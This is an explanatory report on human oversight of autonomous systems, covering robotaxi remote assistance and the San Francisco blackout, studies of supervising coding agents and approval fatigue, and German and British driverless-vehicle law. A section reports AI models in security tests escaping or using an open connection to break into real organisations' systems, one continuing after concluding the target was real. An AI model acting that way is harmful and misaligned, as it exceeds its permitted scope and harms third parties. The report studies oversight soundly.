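Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area.

Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. A similar reduction would lower the estimate of 21 robots to between 7 and 13. The drop was 36 per cent even for the display with automatic firing, which should have left participants with the least to do. The advice on busy periods led participants to become so absorbed in fixing predicted schedule conflicts that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively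 controlling even the four they had.

With only three people per display, these percentages are rough, and the researchers caution against applying them to other kinds of work. The experiment also measured delays rather than error rates, so it can't show how many more mistakes a person makes with each added drone. In earlier simulations cited in the paper, one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on the level of autonomy. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new model and reports that it is more accurate than earlier ones.

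Robotaxi assistants can each cover more vehicles than a person who has to spot problems, because they only answer requests. Their measured workload leaves out problems the software fails to detect, so a low workload is not evidence that the cars are driving well.

### Staffing at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, released unusually detailed figures in November 2023, shortly after it stopped its driverless service. Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) reports that Cruise's cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. If each car occupied one assistant throughout that time, the fan-out was 25 to 50 cars per assistant.

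Cruise employed more people than that, with roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. On these figures, an assistant would have been busy between 30 and 80 per cent of the time. The true figure was probably lower, because the cars resolved many requests before anyone looked at them. Cruise said its assistants answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds, and this spare capacity may explain why.

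Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. That is more than twice Cruise's ratio, but the two are not directly comparable because Waymo's figure includes cars that are parked or charging, while Cruise counted only cars on the road.

If each request took one minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of the 3,000 vehicles. If every vehicle sent a request at once, clearing the queue would take about 43 minutes, and the average wait would be more than 20. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the whole fleet is never on the road at once and Waymo would not tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often its vehicles receive help.

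The same assumptions show why such a service can work well on an ordinary day. If each vehicle sent one request an hour at a random time, the assistants would receive about 50 a minute and could answer 70. The number of requests would vary from minute to minute but exceed 70 in only about three minutes out of 1,000. Because the assistants share one queue, a busy spell for some cars is usually offset by a quiet one for others.

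But that works only if the cars need help for unrelated reasons. If one event doubled the rate to 100 requests a minute, the queue would grow by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, about 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would wait more than four minutes for an assistant. An hour-long surge would add only about 4 per cent to the day's total requests, so a manager looking at daily averages would hardly notice it.

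### The San Francisco power cut

Such an event occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car should proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

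Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog. According to the timeline in Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

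Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some news reports misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as those involving dark traffic lights. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining vehicles.

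The average rate of requests can't explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings over those 11 hours come to about 640 an hour. Even if every crossing had required a one-minute answer, that would be only 15 per cent of the 4,200 an hour in the illustration. The requests must have come much closer together, and the illustration probably overstates the assistants' capacity. They were also serving other cities, there may have been fewer than 70 of them that evening, and some requests may have taken longer than a minute.

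The power cut also undermined the assumption that each car's problem is separate. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, points out that stalled robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. An assistant who answered requests in the order they arrived could tell a car to proceed while the car blocking it was still waiting for an answer. A car that got through one intersection soon reached another dark traffic light and could send another request.

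Poor mobile coverage may have contributed. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. If so, more assistants would have helped less than the queueing calculation suggests, because assistants can't answer a request until it reaches them.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports him. The cars could cross dark intersections, but Waymo had not adapted its confirmation requests to the size of its fleet. It had introduced them early in its deployment, when a blackout would have affected far fewer cars. The requests had worked in smaller outages, which may have made the weakness harder to see.

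### A second queue for emergency crews

The same surge overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They were also receiving about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual.

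A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff didn't record many others because they had more urgent work. The city also acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, although the ambulance and fire records describe specific vehicles in the way.

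Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, probably in part because its cars still had to park or return to their depots through streets without working traffic lights. A company that waits for a backlog before withdrawing its cars may therefore act too late, particularly if the withdrawal itself produces more requests.

### Staffing for failures that happen together

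A company that employs enough supervisors for the average day will have too few when one cause affects many vehicles at once. Delay also does the most harm then, because a blackout or earthquake that stops the cars also puts more ambulances on the road. Companies should therefore base the number of supervisors on the largest number of vehicles that could plausibly need help at the same time and how long each can safely wait.

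Staffing for a surge may require far more people than a company could keep on duty. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage had needed a one-minute answer and none could wait more than two minutes, Waymo would have needed about 415 assistants, almost six times the 70 it had two months later. Most would have nothing to do on a normal day, and long idle periods cause problems with attention. A company can keep some people on call, but they may arrive after the worst of the surge.

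It is usually better to reduce the number of simultaneous requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant about dark traffic lights. One person's decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, which should let it act sooner.

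The threshold rule supports this change, because a needless request does much more harm in a blackout than on an ordinary day. It may hold a car in an intersection for several minutes and delay every request behind it. As the queue grows, the software should send only the questions whose answers matter most. But cars then proceed with less human checking, and if someone marks a region wrongly, every car in it gets the same wrong information.

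Limiting the number of cars in one district would also reduce the largest possible surge, but passengers would wait longer. Withdrawing cars as soon as lights begin to fail would reduce it too. But remote staff can't solve every shared problem. During San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy traffic, according to a photo caption in Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026). Those cars needed tow trucks, so a company has to plan for a surge in work on the street as well as in the control room.

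Outsiders can't yet tell whether Waymo has enough people for another event of this size. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, the company's representatives said they could bring in more remote assistants when demand rose but did not say how many staff it had added for surges. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans in exercises with the city. An exercise could measure how long requests wait when hundreds arrive together, which a ratio of assistants to cars doesn't show. From July 2026, California requires companies to let emergency crews reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds. Waymo would have missed that limit by more than 50 minutes if the longest call in December had been on hold throughout.

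## How people supervise software agents

People who run several AI software agents at once usually supervise them while doing other work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it can study how its customers use them. Nearly half of the agent actions in the paper's sample involved software engineering, and most of the evidence on supervising agents also comes from programmers.

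### Where a person can enter the cycle

Suppose a programmer at the delivery-robot company asks an agent to correct the arrival times on the company's website. The agent's software passes the request to a language model, which produces a plan and a first action, such as opening a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or stops to ask a question, or until the programmer interrupts it.

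She can enter this cycle at several points, and her silence has a different effect at each.

| Point in the cycle | What she can do | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Set permissions for files, accounts and commands | The default permissions apply |
| Plan | Edit or reject it | The agent waits, if it needs her approval |
| Single action | Approve or refuse it | The agent waits, if it needs her approval |
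| While the agent works | Watch, interrupt or take over | The agent continues |
| Finished result | Test, correct or discard it | The agent's changes remain |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, an interface that offers most of these options. A person can edit the agent's plan, take over its web browser, and check a summary of its work at the end. The agent also needs the person's approval before it does anything irreversible.

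Permissions are an agent's operating limits, and they work best when something other than the model enforces them. If a programmer's agent has no password for the customer database, it can't easily change the database's records. A written instruction to leave the database alone is weaker, because nothing stops the agent if the model misreads the instruction.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers decide explicitly how much oversight to require for each kind of sensitive action, such as transferring money, deleting data, handling passwords, changing permissions or sending messages to outsiders. The actions with the most serious effects generally call for a preview or a person's approval.

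### Who does the engineer's and technician's work

The company that develops the model fills most of the engineer's role. It trains the model, influences how readily the agent stops to ask a question, and often designs the approval screens. An administrator at the customer's company has a role closer to the technician's, configuring what the agent can access and checking that the limits hold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, administrators can set the default approval mode and forbid some actions altogether. The user is the operator, who sets the task, answers the agent's questions and reviews the result.

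Users also often do some of the administrator's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a particular programming language, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A user can widen the agent's operating limits this way in a few seconds, perhaps to stop an annoying prompt.

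*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the user already has too many roles. While trying to finish her own task, she also grants permissions, checks the agent's accuracy, judges whether its steps are safe and tries to foresee their consequences. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) argues that accountability requires at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Dividing the work can leave nobody in that position. For example, a programmer knows what her website should show but may not know which databases her account can reach, while the administrator may know about the databases but not the website.

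### From approving to monitoring

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users who found this tiresome could have every action approved automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 study shows that users did this more often as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

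Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.)

A change in how people supervise could explain these increases. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom have to interrupt. Once they turn on auto-approval, interrupting is their main way to correct the agent before it finishes. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that they are still monitoring.

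That interpretation is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments. A user who interrupted 9 per cent of turns at random would produce the same figure. The study didn't measure how many errors users let through or how many interruptions were unnecessary.

Users' reasons for interrupting are only partly reassuring. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

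Experience may not be the only cause of the change. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may already have differed from most newcomers when they signed up.

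Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These stops are useful, but like a robotaxi's requests for help, they don't catch errors that the model makes confidently.

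### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve a long series of prompts may stop paying close attention to them, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which shows that they are willing to disagree with it when they have something substantial to consider.

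Anthropic tested the approvals directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

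An automatic classifier, which reviews each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review to the classifier would have provided little extra protection while interrupting people throughout their work.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Attention generally declines during monitoring, which may explain part of the drop. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so some of those who reached 50 may have been careless from the start.

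The experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a blocked action. That suggests the classifier is far from blocking everything, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

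Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

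On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which wouldn't depend on a person or a classifier noticing the danger.

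### Reviewing finished work

A user who leaves an agent to work alone can still check its output. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 participants six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks, made an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and made an error that the checks missed in the other two. The experimenters had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

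Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners 17 per cent. Anthropic has suggested that experienced users may have developed better instincts for when to intervene, but people who said they had more experience with agents did no better than the others. People may need to know the work itself to recognise an agent's mistakes, because practice with the agent may mainly teach them how to use it.

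Finding out about mistakes seemed to help participants catch later ones. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the experimenters had shown them their first-round results. They fixed half the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks are too few to establish how quickly the effect of a visible failure wears off. Four of the six tasks in the experiment contained an error, so a user with a more reliable agent would get fewer reminders to check.

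A better display may not solve the problem. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company used a browsing agent for several tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts they completed on the set tasks, 16 were wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online order and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

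The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a clear summary of its steps could make a wrong answer more convincing.

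These findings support the view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people need to be able to see what an agent is doing without relying on the agent. Checking the order itself is better than reading the agent's description of it. It is less clear whether professionals do this in their daily work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A programmer who knows her own code may catch more problems than the participants did, unless a deadline leaves her no time to check.

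### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents, gives a rough idea of how much help agents need on longer work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

So agents that succeed on long tasks have often had help. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many others failed because nobody intervened in time. It also can't show whether the successful ones would have failed without help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

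People have limited time to supervise agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. If the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have given each hour of agent work about 19 minutes of attention. They also had research to do, so they must have left much of the agents' work unwatched while it was under way.

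### The test environments that were open to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

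In the tests, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in writing that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. In six runs, models reached real systems and gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in one case obtaining several hundred rows of data from a live database.

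The earliest incident happened in April, but neither company knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

This was mainly a failure in the kind of work a technician does. Before the first run, someone should have tested whether the machines could reach the internet, just as a proper installation test should have kept the faulty sensor off the Lion Air aircraft. Anthropic acknowledges that such careful checks, and live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

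Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it. The review covered 141,006 runs, so a person who read 100 at random would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of picking one of the six. An automatic alarm for any outside connection would have been more practical. Most alarms for rare events are false, but every outside connection deserves investigation in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

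Having a person approve each action might not have prevented the intrusions either. A reviewer who had also been told the environment was sealed would have had good reason to think every target was fictional. She could have read each command carefully and still approved an attack on a real company, because the mistake was in the setup.

The models did not reliably stop themselves. In the four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued. In another incident, a newer model stopped after reaching the same conclusion about its target. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

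Accounts of the incidents also differ. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of the test environment, whereas Anthropic says they used a connection that was already open and did not deliberately try to escape. If Anthropic is right, checking the connection would have prevented these incidents, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models, which exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic has an interest in the milder account. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

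A company can also intervene on many agents at once. After discovering the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. These steps limited further harm, but they came after the agents had reached another company's systems.

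### Approving every action or being able to intervene

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. Lawmakers who want the same for agents could require a person to approve every action, or only require that people can intervene effectively. In its February study, Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents are interrupted less often, but the experiment with dangerous commands supports its doubts about approval.

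The best argument for requiring approval is that some actions cannot be undone. Once the programmer's agent has emailed the wrong arrival time to every customer, interrupting it does not help. Making the agent wait for approval also protects a user who has left her desk. An approval rule is easier to enforce, too, because a log can record whether someone approved an action, whereas a company might claim that a stop button provides an "effective power to intervene" even if nobody has time to press it.

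Requiring approval for every action uses up people's attention on harmless ones. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would send eight prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. People might read eight prompts properly, though neither of Anthropic's studies tested this. The estimate relies on Claude's own classifications. An agent's software would also have to identify an irreversible action before it could ask for approval.

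People find ways around rules that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A law could forbid that mode, but users who can't turn off permission prompts can still approve them without reading them.

For most coding work, the ability to intervene seems the better requirement, with approval needed only for the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage. For that ability to be real, a user whose agent is allowed to delete files has to be able to restore them, or the agent should work on a copy until she accepts the changes. She also needs a way to check the result without relying on the agent's summary.

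Companies could test how well their users supervise an agent by planting errors in its work, as two experiments did, and counting both the errors users miss and their needless interruptions. If users miss most of the planted errors, the company should narrow the agent's permissions and check that the new limits hold before the agent starts work.

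## How laws divide duties between makers, operators and supervisors

People who use software agents can mostly decide how closely to supervise them. A company that runs driverless shuttles on public roads has less freedom, because the law assigns duties to particular people before the first trip. Laws on vehicles, drones, high-risk AI and weapons give these people different titles, so it is more informative to compare who sets the system's limits under each law, who maintains it, who monitors it, who must intervene and with what qualifications, and who pays if someone is hurt.

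Germany's rules for driverless vehicles assign these duties in unusual detail. Its road traffic act has allowed SAE Level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas since 2021. An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022), sets out the detailed rules on approvals, inspections and qualifications.

### Germany's manufacturers and keepers

A manufacturer has to convince Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) that a driverless vehicle is safe before anyone may operate it. The application includes an operating manual, plans for functional safety and IT security, and a catalogue of test scenarios. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle can cope with conditions that may occur in service but that testers can't reproduce. After approval, nobody may use a modified vehicle until the KBA approves the change. This rule presumably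 covers software, in which case the release that changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses would have needed approval first.

The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, normally the operating company in the case of a shuttle service. The keeper marks the operating area on a map, and a second authority, usually a state one, decides whether to approve it. That authority checks that the vehicle can handle the area on its own, that the roads meet its technical needs, and that it won't significantly endanger people beyond the ordinary risk of local traffic. It can also forbid the keeper from carrying passengers or goods for an initial period.

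When the authority judges whether an area is suitable, it disregards unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure. Some limit is reasonable, because nobody can plan for everything. But a company might call a city-wide power cut unforeseeable, while its critics would say that every city has one eventually. San Francisco's experience suggests that an authority should decide whether such a power cut counts as unforeseeable before it approves a large fleet.

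The keeper is also responsible for maintenance. Each day before service, someone must take the vehicle on a test drive to activate its systems, then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety electronics. The vehicle needs a full inspection every 90 days, following the manufacturer's manual, and an official roadworthiness test every six months. Most private cars in Germany need that test only every two years.

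Unlike the 737 MAX's "on-condition" maintenance, this schedule requires technicians to look for a faulty sensor even without a warning. How much they find depends on the checks in the manual. A daily check that only confirms a camera is working would miss one that points a degree to the side.

The people responsible for this work must either have passed the master craftsman's examination in vehicle mechanics, or have an engineering degree or technician's certificate and at least three years' experience with motor vehicles. They must also complete a course with the manufacturer.

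### Germany's technical supervision

German law defines the technical supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*) as a natural person, meaning an individual human, who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

Suppose a removal van blocks a shuttle's lane, and the only way past crosses a solid white line. The software is not allowed to break the traffic rule on its own, so it puts the shuttle into a minimal risk condition, which German law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. It then proposes a way around the van and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. The shuttle stays where it is unless she approves the manoeuvre. She is therefore in the loop in the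 strict sense for this decision, although the shuttle drives the rest of the route without her.

The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse those that would endanger people. That check would do less to prevent an error like the one in Austin, where the assistant gave false information rather than a dangerous path.

Section 1f of the road traffic act lists the supervisor's duties. She must assess proposed manoeuvres, deactivate the driving function as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary, evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and contact the passengers when it enters a minimal risk condition. Each duty arises when the vehicle sends a signal or stops. She and the passengers may deactivate the vehicle at any time, but she doesn't have to watch it continuously. As with the robotaxi companies' remote assistants, nobody has the task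 of noticing errors the software misses.

Her duties after a stop are stricter. Before she lets the shuttle continue, she must investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the shuttle manually until someone permanently repairs it. The technician in Manado who reset the Lion Air aircraft's system until its tests passed would not have met that standard. Read literally, the duty to investigate also applies to the removal van, so she would need to make a record every time a blocked lane stopped a shuttle in this way. Those records would be useful evidence, but making them would limit how many shuttles she could handle.

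The law requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor "with sufficient time" when she needs to act, but it does not specify a number of seconds, whereas UN R157 specifies ten. The provisions on technical supervision also do not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee.

### The supervisor's qualifications

A supervisor in Germany needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete a course with the manufacturer, hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class and have no more than three penalty points on her driving record.

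With the vehicle keeper's consent, the supervising engineer may use assistants who have three years' work experience in transport or the motor trade instead of a degree. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Those who approve manoeuvres also need a driving licence. A former bus driver could therefore probably do much of the daily work, with the engineer responsible for it.

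An engineering degree should help a supervisor find out why a shuttle stopped, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether the road beyond a removal van is clear. The assistants' practical test may better predict who will do this well. Oddly, the ordinance appears to require the yearly test only of assistants, while the supervisor needs just the initial course.

The German digital industry association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that keepers should be able to appoint a company as technical supervision, with clearly assigned jobs inside it, so that fleets can grow more easily. A service that runs day and night needs several people, and a company can cover shifts and sickness better than one engineer can. But the present rule ensures that a particular person with known qualifications has investigated each stop. A compromise could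 be to let a company hold the role but require it to name the qualified person on duty for each vehicle at all times.

German law treats remote driving separately, in an ordinance of 2025 on people who steer a vehicle from a distance.

### How far Germany has tried this out

Germany has had little chance to test its legal design. On 27 April 2026, the KBA told the parliament's research service that no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit. Many German cities have Level 4 public transport trials, but the ordinance requires trials of driverless functions to have a supervisor on site who monitors the vehicle permanently. Such trials can show how the vehicles drive, but they provide little evidence about how well an engineer in a control room supervises several shuttles that nobody monitors permanently.

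In May 2026, an amendment to the German road traffic act made EU type approval an alternative to the German permit. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), did not change the definition of technical supervision or the duties listed in section 1f. According to the research service, EU approval is available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

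The amendment left the act and the ordinance slightly inconsistent. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which records the version that parliament adopted, changed the ordinance only in its section on testing permits. The ordinance therefore still lists a German operating permit, or a KBA finding that a foreign permit is equivalent, among the conditions for approving an operating area. An authority can probably reconcile the two texts, since an act takes precedence over an ordinance. Until one does, a keeper with an EU-approved shuttle can't be sure which documents the authority will require.

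### Who pays under German law

The keeper of a vehicle must compensate people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The only general exception is force majeure, which doesn't normally include a technical defect or a mistake by the vehicle's software. If an automated driving function caused the harm, the keeper's liability for injuries and deaths is capped at €10 million, twice the ordinary limit. Every vehicle must have liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer without first proving who made the mistake.

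Under German law, the supervisor is harder to hold liable than a human driver. If a driver has an accident, the law presumes that she was at fault unless she can show that she took proper care. It makes no such presumption against the technical supervision, so a claimant has to prove that the supervisor negligently or deliberately breached her duties. This seems fair, because the supervisor depends on what the vehicle shows her.

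The manufacturer is liable for defects in the product. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in a very complex system. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The research service reports that insurers that have paid a victim currently often struggle to recover the money from the manufacturer, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the vehicle's data.

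### Britain's authorised companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives companies a larger role. An *authorised self-driving entity*, which might be the manufacturer or the software developer, gets the vehicle authorised and is responsible for how it drives. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs an attentive driver, such as a Ford using BlueCruise, would fail this test no matter how rarely the driver had to act.

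Some authorised vehicles will need a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, she is generally not guilty of an offence if it speeds or runs a red light. She becomes responsible for the driving again when she takes control, or when the time allowed after a request to take over runs out. She remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

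In Germany, a driver using a Level 3 system must take over both when the system asks and when she notices, or ought to notice, that the conditions for using it no longer hold. A driver watching a film may therefore have to notice a snowstorm that the car has not reported.

For journeys without a user-in-charge, the British Act makes a licensed operating company responsible for detecting and responding to problems. On paper this goes further than section 1f of the German act, because the duty to detect doesn't depend on a signal from the vehicle. But the British Act does not describe the person in the control room or require her to have an engineering degree, and it leaves the licence conditions largely to regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so it may not be clear until then how demanding the licences are.

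### The US proposal for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar shift of responsibility from individuals to companies. Under its ordinary rules for small commercial drones, a certificated remote pilot is responsible for each flight. *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published in August 2025, proposes a new Part 108 of the FAA's regulations. The operating company would be responsible for the flights, and its staff would not need pilot certificates.

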